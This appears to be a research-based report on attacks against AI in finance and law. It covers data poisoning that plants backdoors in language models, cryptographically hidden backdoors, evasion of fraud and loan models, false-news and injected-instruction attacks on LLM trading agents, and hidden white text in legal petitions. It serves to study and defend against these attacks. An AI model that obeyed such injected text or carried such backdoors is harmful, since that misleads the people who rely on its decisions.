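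Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence. They took genuine transfers, kept the amount and time, replaced details such as the recipient and the internet address, and trained the detector to treat the results as fraud. Average losses to an attacker who knew nothing about the detector fell by 99% for XGBoost, a tree-based detector, but by only 6% for the combined detector. Average losses to an attacker with full knowledge fell by between 24% and 76%. The defence also increased false alarms by between 13% and 83%. Most of the benefit came from blocking the first fraud against each victim. Once one fraud had passed, the detectors were still poor at stopping later ones. Searching the training data for outliers brought no consistent benefit, which is unsurprising, since the attacker had designed the transfers to look typical of each customer.

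### A few hundred documents

The dilution argument does not hold for backdoors in language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest of these received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They trained the rest, which were all of the two smallest sizes, on half or twice the amount that the rule prescribes.

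The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

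A likely reason is that ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so they don't counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones. In the invented fraud detector, by contrast, every honest payment moves the average back towards normal. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

General damage to a model still seems to depend on the poisoned share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching pairs of language models, one on clean text and one with a share ε of its text corrupted. They compared the pair's perplexity on clean text:

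Δ(ε) = P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ

If training responds smoothly to the poison, the exponent a should normally be 2. The loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small shift in the parameters barely raises it, and halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter. But the exponents Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers. They prove that such exponents require a break in smoothness, and suggest that the break arises because a model learns much of what it knows from rare examples. An attacker therefore has to corrupt a noticeable share of the data to make a model worse at everything, but may need only a few hundred documents to plant a backdoor.

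The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues are more relevant to specialised systems. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data for the Llama model grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on old contracts could not rely on the size of its archive to protect it. But the attacker in this experiment wrote both the request and the model's answer, whereas the other side in a negotiation writes only the contract. The firm's own lawyers write the comments that the model learns to imitate.

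The backdoors in these experiments are also simple, such as making a model write gibberish or switch to German. Making it approve one company's indemnity clause would be much subtler, and nobody knows whether subtler behaviour takes more documents. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

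### From a web page into the training data

The attacker still has to get the documents into the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, describes two ways to do this. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, which many developers use as training data. Souly and colleagues cite the 2023 paper's estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of a widely used training set called Dolma.

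That work did not test whether poisoned text would survive the filters that developers apply before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested this for public comment sections, a route that would also suit someone writing propaganda for chatbots to absorb. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4%. They then inserted comments into stored copies of such pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for the training set Dolma 3. Multiplying the three percentages gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. Advertisements did not work because their text never appeared in the extracted pages.

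At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would need to try about 190,000, which is feasible with automated commenting. But comparing these comments with the documents in the earlier experiments favours the attacker, because the comments averaged about 38 words, while the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. A comment also shares its page with other text. Nobody has shown that 250 comments are enough to plant a backdoor.

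Graf and colleagues tested whether comment-like text changes a model's preferences, for example between Boeing and Airbus. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, the poisoned model favoured that choice in 54.0% of pairs and the clean model in 51.3%. The smallest models kept about 40% of the effect after this tuning, and the largest kept less than 15%.

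Souly and colleagues, however, describe one study in which gibberish backdoors survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and another in which larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, though the researchers had planted those after the original training. Later training may correct a slight preference more easily than a backdoor, because it offers many chances to correct the preference but almost never includes the backdoor's rare trigger. Poisoned web text is a plausible risk for a bank or law firm that builds on someone else's model, but none of these experiments followed an attack from a web page through to a wrong decision in a specialised system.

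### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A malicious supplier has more power than someone who posts comments, because the supplier controls the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a supplier can hide a backdoor from any practical test of the model's answers. The method uses a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check. The altered model checks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input. If it finds one, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it answers exactly as the unaltered model would. A bank without the key could test a loan model for years without finding an input that triggers the backdoor.

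Anyone who inspects this model's internals could still find the part that checks signatures. For certain simple kinds of network, the paper gives another construction that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, stays hidden even from someone with the full model and its training data. It does not prove this for the large networks behind today's language models.

The result also has little bearing on outsiders who can only contribute data. Even with a corrupt supplier's help, a thief would have to fit the hidden signal into the input, and a card payment has far less room for it than a photograph because the bank calculates most of the features itself.

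## Can fraudsters beat the models that score payments, loans and accounts?

A thief with a stolen card chooses how much to spend, when, and at which merchant. He also knows a few fixed details, such as the card's brand. But much of a fraud score comes from things he can't see, such as the cardholder's usual spending and the number of recent frauds at the merchant's terminal. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, describe a payment from the thief's side as

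x = (c, k, u),

where c holds the features he controls, k those he knows but can't change, and u those hidden from him. He picks c after seeing only k, and the bank's detector then judges all three together.

The thief also can't practise, because each test of the detector is itself a theft, and a refusal may get the card blocked. Even when a payment is approved, he can't be sure it has escaped detection. As *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* points out, investigators may look at it afterwards and block the card then. He has a limited supply of cards, so he has to decide how many to use for learning what passes and how many to keep for exploiting it. If he takes too long, the bank may have retrained the model.

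A fraudster has an easier job in one respect than someone attacking an image classifier. Investigators see only the payments the software rates most suspicious, so a fraud that gets past it doesn't have to look normal to a person.

The attacker in the Milan poisoning experiments planted malware to read a victim's past transfers, which is much harder than buying a stolen card. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that most fraudsters don't consider the cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a new card.

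### Why the standard attacks do badly

Lunghi (2025), in a doctoral thesis at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, argues that the best-known attacks work poorly for card fraud because their designers had a different attacker in mind. The Boundary Attack, for instance, uses many queries to keep the altered input close to the original, which is of no use to a thief, and it needs feature values that the thief cannot see. An attack through a substitute model requires labelled payments to train the substitute, and banks do not publish those.

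Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) tested several existing attacks under the conditions of card fraud, and payments chosen at random did better than all of them. A bank whose testers tried the standard attacks and failed would therefore learn very little about its exposure to fraud.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes a method that cuts the number of queries an attacker needs by about 75% by picking out the few features most worth changing. An attack that would otherwise need 1,000 queries would still need about 250, each of them an attempted payment.

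### Learning while stealing

FRAUD-RLA, the attack that Lunghi and colleagues designed for this setting, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The attack needs no data from the bank beforehand. For each stolen card, the program feeds the known features into a small neural network, which returns a probability distribution over the features the thief controls, including how they should vary together. The program draws one payment from this distribution and submits it. It receives a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it doesn't, and adjusts the network to make choices like the rewarded ones more likely.

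The researchers ran the attack on simulated card payments, real European card payments from 2013, and three artificial classification problems. Each detector combined a learned model, either a random forest or a neural network, with a rule that rejected any payment with a feature among the 10% most extreme values. For comparison, they also ran simpler attacks and gave them a sample of genuine payments to imitate.

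On the simulated payments, with the histories of both the customer and the terminal hidden, the average share of frauds that passed was:

| Detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | All 4,000 | Best imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

Both models had missed 18% or 19% of ordinary frauds in this data. So after 4,000 attempts against the forest, the attack's success rate was only about ten percentage points higher than that of ordinary fraud, and two points higher than that of imitation. If the thief loses a card with each refusal, he would have used up about 2,880 cards against the forest. Against the neural network he would have lost 120, half of them in the first 300 attempts.

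The hidden history seems to have protected the forest, since the attack reached 75% when it controlled every feature. The same history hardly helped the neural network. This may be because a reassuring amount can outweigh a suspicious history in a neural network, whereas a tree may reject a payment on the history alone, but the experiments did not test this.

The gap between the two detectors also appeared in the other data. On the artificial problems, when the attacker could not control three quarters of the features, between 87% and 96% of attempts got past the neural network. The random forest let through 3% and 7% on the two easier problems and 61% on the hardest, where it was a poor classifier anyway. It was also among the better detectors in the Milan experiments. On the simulated payments, the two models were equally good at catching ordinary fraud, so a bank's usual tests would not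 have revealed the difference between them.

These percentages don't measure how well a thief would do against a real bank. Lunghi and colleagues balanced their datasets so that half of the payments were fraudulent, a far higher share than a real bank sees. The forest's precision and recall on the simulated data imply that it flagged about 4% of honest payments. As in the Milan experiments, a real detector would have to be more lenient, which should help the thief.

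The fraudster also benefits from having many attempts, but only in the laboratory. He gets 4,000, each with an immediate and accurate answer. Each attempt starts afresh, so his earlier frauds never show up in the history of a card or a terminal. A real bank would notice a run of frauds at one merchant, and it limits how often a card can be used. Lunghi and colleagues say the attack is not ready for use on a real system, partly for such reasons and partly because it can't yet handle features that are categories rather than numbers. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* raises but does not answer the question of how many cards a thief would need to become a serious threat.

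### Shifting columns that nobody can read

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a more alarming result in *Foe for Fraud*, but their attacker is much less realistic. They trained a logistic regression on the same European payments from 2013, gave the attacker full access to the model, and applied the fast gradient sign method with ε = 2.2. Recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56. The attack made the model miss 36 frauds it had previously detected, and 34 of those also fooled a random forest trained on the same data.

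To protect customers, the publishers of this dataset replaced nearly all the original columns with 28 principal components, each a weighted mixture of the originals, and left only the time and the amount unchanged. In the one altered fraud that Fok and colleagues print in full, the amount drops from 19.73 to 17.53, the time moves by 2.2 seconds, and each of the 28 components moves up or down by 2.2 units. A thief could easily spend 2.20 less, but he can't set a component directly. Without the weights used in the mixtures, nobody can work out which payment, if any, would produce those 28 shifts together, and no one has shown that such a payment exists.

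Another result suggests that the experiment understates the attack. Recall stayed at 0.56 however far the researchers raised ε, and they suggest that the attack had reached the limit of its effectiveness. But a logistic regression has no such limit, because each increase in ε lowers the score further and a large enough step must get every fraud through. Rounding is a more likely explanation. The attack's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's estimated probability of fraud. If p is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, the gradient is zero and the attack leaves the payment unchanged. An attacker who dealt with the rounding should be able to push recall well below 0.56, but still couldn't turn the altered data into a real payment.

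### Why loans are easier than payments

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters which fields an attacker can change in practice. The study attacked neural networks trained on several financial datasets, again with full access. After every step of the attack, software repaired the record to keep it valid. For example, a card had to be of one type, and a loan's monthly instalment had to match its amount, interest rate and term. In another version, the attack could alter only the fields that a real attacker might influence.

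On a dataset of online card payments, valid records that changed the model's decision averaged 93.7 per run. Limiting the attack to fields that a fraudster could influence cut this to 4.3, out of a test set of roughly 11,800. On loans from the company Lending Club the same limit did no harm to the attack at all. It changed 2,832.3 decisions, about one in ten. (When the researchers instead ran an attack that ignored the rules and discarded its invalid records afterwards, they were left with 3.7, the same trap as in the network-traffic test by Silva and colleagues.)

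A card fraud detector relies heavily on fields that the bank or its suppliers calculate, while a loan model relies more on what the applicant enters, such as income and the loan's purpose, amount and term. A borrower is therefore better placed than a card thief to manipulate the model's inputs, though this advantage may end once the lender asks for a payslip. Some of these changes don't require lying, because an applicant can ask for a smaller loan over a different term and may be given it.

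There are two reasons to discount the loan result somewhat. The model was poor even before the attack, scoring 0.31 on a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall, where guessing would have scored 0.20. The count of changed decisions also includes sound borrowers whom the attack made look risky, which no applicant would want. FraudBench also gives some reason for caution about tree-based models. Under a black-box attack that ignored the validity rules, a tree-based model did worse than the neural network on the online card payments, and it did better only when the researchers discarded the invalid records.

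An applicant may also influence the history of their own bank account, which some models process as a sequence of transactions. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes experiments by Fursov and colleagues in which changing one or two records in such a sequence fooled the model more than 80% of the time, without access to its internals. An applicant can easily and legally add a payment to their own account, but altering an old one is difficult and illegal.

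### From a wrong score to a financial loss

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) tries to express such damage in terms that a bank's risk managers use. It also discusses fraud detection, but its results come from data on loan defaults. An attacker with full access to a neural network could change each input feature by up to a twentieth of its standard deviation.

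The network's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good borrower, fell from 0.735 to 0.658. Random guessing would give 0.5. Its calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted probability of default and the share of borrowers who actually default, rose from 0.045 to 0.081. Banks care about calibration because they use the predicted probabilities, not just the ranking of borrowers, to set interest rates and reserves.

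For each loan, the expected loss is

probability of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed.

It rose by 5% over the whole portfolio. Value at risk, here the loss the bank should exceed only one time in twenty, rose by 2%. Expected shortfall, the average loss in those worst cases, rose by 0.7%.

The 5% seems to measure a change in the bank's estimate of its losses, and should not be read as money that fraudsters could take. The attack pushed every score in the wrong direction, making defaulters look safer and good borrowers look riskier. Most borrowers are good, so the average predicted probability of default should go up, as should any expected loss calculated from the predictions. The study's formula suggests that it calculated expected loss this way. If so, the attack made the bank's estimate worse but didn't change what borrowers owed or repaid. A real fraudster would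 lower only his own score, which would make the bank's expected loss look too small.

A second study from the same month shows how much the estimated cost of an attack depends on how it is calculated. In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025), AUROC fell by 4% to 9%, no more than in Baviskar's experiment. But the attack added $3.34 million to the expected loss on 10,000 loans in calm economic conditions, or $334 per loan on top of the original $157. The paper calls this a doubling, though its figures imply that the loss roughly tripled. Value at risk and expected shortfall barely moved. Similar falls in AUROC produced a 5% rise in one study and a rise of more than 200% in the other, so neither result is much use to a bank that wants to know what an attack would cost.

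### Companies that write their own figures

A company that wants to deceive investors has nearly every advantage that the card thief lacks. US-listed companies file an annual report called a 10-K, and investors and regulators put its figures into published formulas. The company writes all the figures, knows the formulas, and can privately test as many versions as it likes before filing one.

Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, worked with accountants and a lawyer to see how far a company could exploit this. They simulated a company trying to raise its earnings per share and lower its M-score, a widely used indicator of manipulated accounts. Business students applied the M-score to Enron before the company collapsed. It is a weighted sum of eight ratios. A score above −1.78 suggests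 manipulation, while a score of −2.50 suggests it is unlikely.

The two goals conflict. The largest weight in the formula belongs to

4.679 × (net income − cash from operations) / total assets,

which grows when a company reports profit that it hasn't received in cash. A company that invents profit worth 5% of its assets adds about 0.23 to its M-score. If it started at −1.90, it would end up at about −1.67 and look suspicious. When the researchers used a standard attack to raise earnings, the M-score usually went up as well, and when they attacked the M-score, earnings went down. The standard attack on earnings met both goals in only 9% to 13% of cases.

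Their own method checks at every step which goal is doing worse and makes nearly all its changes to improve that one. It measures progress on a logarithmic scale, so a huge gain in earnings can't make up for a worse M-score. It may change an item only in ways that accountants have seen in real frauds, such as recording sales that never happened or treating maintenance costs as investment. To keep the accounts consistent, it also updates every total that depends on the changed item.

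The data covered 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed frauds. When the method could change items by up to 5%, it met both goals in 49% of the reports. With limits of 10% to 40%, it did so in 61% to 66%. The same changes also worked fairly well against a different fraud formula that the method had not been designed to beat, with earnings rising and both fraud scores falling in 27% to 37% of the reports.

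The paper's abstract says that in about half of cases a company could inflate its earnings by 100% to 200% while cutting its fraud score by 15%. The averages are less dramatic. Under the loosest limit, the M-score fell by 15.5% and earnings rose by 57.6%, and even these figures are not ordinary percentages. The researchers divide each change by the average size of the old and new values:

(new − old) / ((|new| + |old|) / 2).

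On this scale, a score of 57.6% means that the earnings of an already profitable company rose by about 81%. But any company that turns a loss into a profit scores 200%, even if it goes from losing a cent per share to earning one. Some of the very large gains may therefore reflect only small changes in earnings.

The researchers also set a low bar for success, counting any fall in the M-score and any rise in earnings. Many of the reports hardly changed on either measure. A fall of 15.5% would take a company from −1.78 to about −2.08, which could reduce the scrutiny of a borderline case, but a company at −1.00 would reach only −1.17 and still look like a manipulator.

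### Would the accounts survive an audit?

The method guarantees only that the figures agree with one another. An auditor has to check them against evidence outside the report, which is easier for some changes than for others. An auditor can write to customers to ask whether they owe the money behind a recorded sale, and can count the stock in a warehouse. It is harder to prove that a company has put a cost in the wrong category or chosen a dishonest rate of depreciation, since both involve judgement. The larger the gain in earnings, the more of it probably has to come from changes that an auditor can check against outside evidence.

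Raff and colleagues say their method does not help a company get past an audit, and they did not test it against one. They mention the press and meetings with investors as further checks. Still, auditors do miss fraud. The 402 companies in the data were real offenders, and the researchers note that such frauds can take years to come to light, if they ever do. The most likely benefit to a dishonest company is that outsiders who use the M-score to choose whom to investigate would look elsewhere first.

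## Can false news or false prices steer automated trading?

Shortly after 1 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, hackers falsely reported on the Associated Press's Twitter account that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 143 points, or 1%, and quickly recovered (MPR News, *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account*, 2013). *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that companies in the broader S&P 500 index lost $136 billion of market value within three minutes. US prosecutors later charged two alleged members of the Syrian Electronic Army over the hoax (U.S. Department of Justice, *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*).

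The false report never appeared on AP's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, so a trader who checked there would have had reason to doubt it. Both people and computers could have traded on the tweet. Many accounts blame automated trading, but Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated systems were involved.

An automated trading system may take in market data, such as prices and orders, and text, such as news and social media posts. An attacker can falsify either.

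### False prices

Before language models began to trade, researchers attacked neural networks that forecast prices from market data. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack on networks that used 25 minutes of a stock's prices to predict whether it would rise or fall over the next five. The researchers computed a single pattern of price changes in advance, averaging about 0.02% of the stock's price, and added it to the data. The networks then predicted a rise about nine times out of ten. Half of the test cases were real rises, so the networks would have predicted a rise fairly often anyway, and the attack changed roughly four predictions in ten. A pattern built for one network worked about as well on the others, which shared its code for preparing the data.

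This attacker has to control the victim's data feed, as a dishonest broker or a hacker would. Someone without that access can still change market data by placing orders. An exchange publishes an order book, which lists how many shares traders are offering to buy or sell at each price. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models that reduced the book to one number:

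average price = Σ (price × shares) / Σ shares.

Suppose an order book holds orders to buy 10,000 shares at $9.00 and sell 10,000 at $9.02, so the average price, weighted by size, is $9.01. An attacker who offers another 1,000 shares at $9.02 raises that average by about a twentieth of a cent, even if nobody accepts the offer. Goldblum and colleagues used the model's gradient to choose which orders to add and when. For Ford shares, one network's accuracy fell from 37% to 7%.

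That attack needed orders worth about $24,000. Across the three stocks and three types of model, the average order value ranged from about $5,000 to $54,000. An attacker would need that much capital if every order went through. Few did, so the average loss was less than a dollar before fees. Random orders worth over $2 million had little effect. The attack hardly worked on Nvidia, whose shares cost about 20 times as much as Ford's and traded less, so each added share moved the average price by a larger step.

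However, this attacker had to know the model and see the next minute of trading in advance to choose the orders. A more realistic version used a fixed sequence of orders prepared on a substitute model. It succeeded on 12% to 40% of the Ford cases that other models had classified correctly. The models were also poor even without an attack. The best was right 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible outcomes. The orders also resemble spoofing, in which a trader fakes supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. The United States banned spoofing in 2010.

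Fooling a trading model doesn't necessarily make money, either. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) simulated a market with 40 investors and a market maker, a trader who constantly offers both to buy and to sell. An adversarial trader cut the market maker's median profit by 8%, compared with 5% for random orders, but the adversarial trader lost money on average.

### False news

A simpler way to attack a language model that trades on news is to publish a lie. Wang and Saxena tested this form of information injection on an agent that makes one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The model receives a stock's price, technical indicators (statistics calculated from past prices) and recent news, and decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The researchers recorded its normal decision, added a false item to the news and counted any change in the action or the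 number of shares as a success. When they repeated the normal case 150 times, the decision never changed.

The study covered about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. In its main comparison, false information changed 62% of decisions on average, while injected instructions changed 14%:

| Text added to the news | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One false fact | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
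| Several sources that seem to agree | 62% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| Vague claims about market mood | 51% |
| Injected instructions | 14% |

A quarter of the injected instructions tried to misuse tools that this agent didn't have. Excluding those, the figure is 16%. The agent already had a fixed trading policy, and few instructions overrode it. False news could work without overriding the policy, because the policy was to act on news. Two templates of about 30 words, one reporting a chief executive's arrest and the other a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, succeeded in every run on all 15 stocks.

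Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. Removing either the named source or the urgent phrasing from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. But this was one story about one stock, with five runs for each wording. In another study by the same researchers, an unsourced headline about an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) led two newer models to sell every time. A false report may therefore succeed without a named source, at least if it mentions an authority.

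Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held back, but only 12% when it would otherwise have bought, because the real indicators already supported buying. The agent distinguished stories about other companies, which changed only 7% of decisions. Adding up to 240 other headlines to the feed did not protect the agent, but these were general market commentary and none contradicted the false information.

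More capable models resisted some of the attacks. Under the five strongest attacks, GPT-4o changed 44% of its decisions and GPT-5 changed 45%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at resisting false facts but worse at resisting invented indicators. These tests labelled the false item as adversarial, a warning the model wouldn't get in practice. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item but changed 46% of its decisions when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines.

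### Several agents instead of one

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena tested a single agent and three multi-agent arrangements on eight stocks. False information changed 75% of the single agent's decisions. In the star arrangement, three analysts reported separately to an agent that combined their views and passed a summary to the trader, and the share of decisions changed fell to 9%. It was 28% in a chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader, and 74% when the analysts debated for two rounds before the trader decided. In every run, at least one agent's output still contained the false story. The trader in the star arrangement received it as one doubtful claim among other evidence, while the debate tended to turn it into an apparent consensus.

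Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found less reason to trust any particular arrangement of agents. They replaced 10% of the news with false articles and counted an attack as successful only if it produced the exact action the attacker wanted. In a system much like the star, attacks succeeded in 6% of attempts to force a sale and 24% of attempts to force a purchase when the agents used GPT-4.1 models. With Qwen3 models, the success rates were 17% and 67%, respectively.

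With GPT-4.1, a majority vote among three analysts stopped over 99% of attempts to force a sale but let through 44% of attempts to force a purchase. On many days one honest analyst already voted to buy, so the attacker needed to corrupt only one other vote.

### How far the results agree

Other studies report much lower success rates than 62%. In a fuller system that Na and colleagues modelled on a trading firm, false articles produced the attacker's chosen action about 20% of the time. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes AutoRedTrader, a program that rewrites fake news in response to the trading agent's reactions. About 69% of its fake items reached the agent's decision, and 26.7% changed the trade. Differences in method could explain much of the gap, since Wang and Saxena counted any change of decision and used a very simple agent.

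Na and colleagues also found that instructions hidden in social media posts succeeded 24% to 30% of the time, slightly more often than the false articles. The difference between 14% and 62% may therefore depend on the agent and on how the attacker phrases the instructions.

An attacker may be able to mislead an automated trading system by altering real news instead of inventing it. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered real headlines on a single day, using look-alike letters from other alphabets and hidden text. A person would see nothing wrong, but the system's language model misjudged whether the news was good or bad. The attack, which is evasion rather than information injection, lowered the system's annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 points in the worst case.

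False news that changes an automated trader's decisions does not reliably lose it money, because the result also depends on how prices move afterwards. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of historical prices and gave each simulated trader $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of credit. A sustained campaign of false good news left the traders $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply. False bad news cost them $309. Na and colleagues replaced one day's decision with the one made after reading false articles, which raised the final value of a $100,000 portfolio by an average of only $4. But when false articles pushed GPT-4.1 agents to buy throughout the three-month test, returns fell by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on how the agents were arranged.

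All of these trades were simulated using historical prices, which could not react to them. Wang and Saxena also put each false item directly into the agent's news, so their figures don't account for the chance that a real agent would never pick it up.

To profit, an attacker would have to trade against the orders the lie produces. One deceived agent committed about $16,000 per false item. Wang and Saxena estimate that an order of this size would move the price against the agent by $5 to $20 across the whole order, and by less for a large company's shares. The attacker would therefore need to deceive many agents at once.

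### From one agent to a falling market

A false report can cause a wider fall in prices only if many agents read it, react in the same way at about the same time, and hold enough of the same stock. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three newer models reacted and then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents traded as those models had.

Each model managed 300 shares. After the false SEC headline, the DeepSeek and Gemini models sold every time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. All three also sold when tested on a replayed hoax from 2000, a fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. When the 2013 tweet was replayed with "Barack Obama" changed to "the President", DeepSeek and Gemini sold over 95% of the time, while Luna almost always held,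 usually because the report was unconfirmed. With Obama's name restored, Gemini sold only 28% of the time and often identified the tweet as a hoax. Tests that reuse famous hoaxes can therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

In the simulated market, a share is worth $100. Buyers who know this purchase 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price falls below $100. If someone sells steadily, the price should settle where

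80 × (100 − price) = shares sold per second.

By the formula, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should lower the price by about $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%. When 400 agents sold the same number of shares within their four-minute decision cycle, the formula gave a fall of $6.25, but the simulated price fell by about 9.6%. Each agent sold everything in one order, and the simulated price reacted more strongly to orders as volatility rose.

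The researchers counted a fall of at least 5% as a crash and varied their assumptions, using DeepSeek's decisions except in the mixed group:

| Assumption | Runs that crashed, 200 agents | Runs that crashed, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five different investing styles | 4% | 100% |
| Only half of the agents see the headline | 0% | 100% |
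| Agents decide at different intervals, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Differences in timing helped most, although 600 agents with different intervals still caused a crash in 97% of runs. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 simulated headline attacks, because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents' selling lowered that average too. A rule that froze the agents' orders after a sudden fall, without input from the model, reduced the drop from about 9.6% to 1.1%. Automatic selling at a 3% loss made matters much worse, because each sale lowered the price and triggered more sales.

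It takes more agents to crash a larger market. When the market was five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. The simulation leaves out much of what happens after a real hoax. Its buyers always value the share at $100, while real buyers might hesitate until someone denied the story. Human traders might also sell on the same report.

### How common are the conditions?

The clearest evidence on the number of AI trading agents comes from the US broker Robinhood, which let customers connect their own agents in May 2026. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for this purpose, according to Robinhood (2026). The company then announced built-in agents for its wider customer base. The 1,500 agents in the deeper simulated market would equal only about 1% of those accounts. But each simulated agent starts with $30,000 in the same stock, and the number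 of Robinhood accounts doesn't show how much money is in them or how it is invested.

It is easier to establish that trading agents share models. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that users choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. *睡着觉也能炒股？* (卜), a Chinese report on the launch, lists three: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Luna is free until the end of the year, so many customers may choose it. However, the built-in agents ask the customer to approve each trade by default, though the customer can turn this setting off. A customer who takes an hour to respond can't join a four-minute wave of selling, and one who reads the headline first may reject the trade.

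Using different models may not make the agents' mistakes independent. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters is equally correlated, n of them are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A result of 1.4 for ten forecasters implies a ρ of about 0.68. They also describe experiments by Ross and colleagues in which AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models behaved more alike. Luna's caution about the 2013 tweet shows that models can still differ on a particular story.

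Evidence is weakest on how many agents trade the same stock with similar instructions and without human approval. The market for a large company's shares would probably absorb their sales. A few hundred agents could be enough to crash the price of a thinly traded company, but nobody has shown that any such company has that many agents among its shareholders.

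## Can a document mislead the AI that lawyers and courts use?

In legal work, the opposing side routinely supplies the documents that an AI system reads, such as a draft contract or a petition that goes to both the judge and the defendant. An attacker who wants to mislead a trading agent, by contrast, has to get a false story into the news it reads.

An attack is also hard to tell from honest legal text. Contracts consist largely of commands, such as what a party "shall" do "notwithstanding any other provision", so a filter that looked only for commands would find them on every page. Some of these commands may legitimately address AI reviewers.

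The crudest attacks hide their text from human readers, often in white letters on a white page, a trick that job applicants also use in résumés. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, written for the bar association of the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, explains that AI systems can still read this text because most of them use software that extracts the characters stored in a PDF, whatever their colour or size. Copying the whole page into a plain text editor also reveals the hidden words. A system that reads the letters from an image of the page would miss white text, as a person would.

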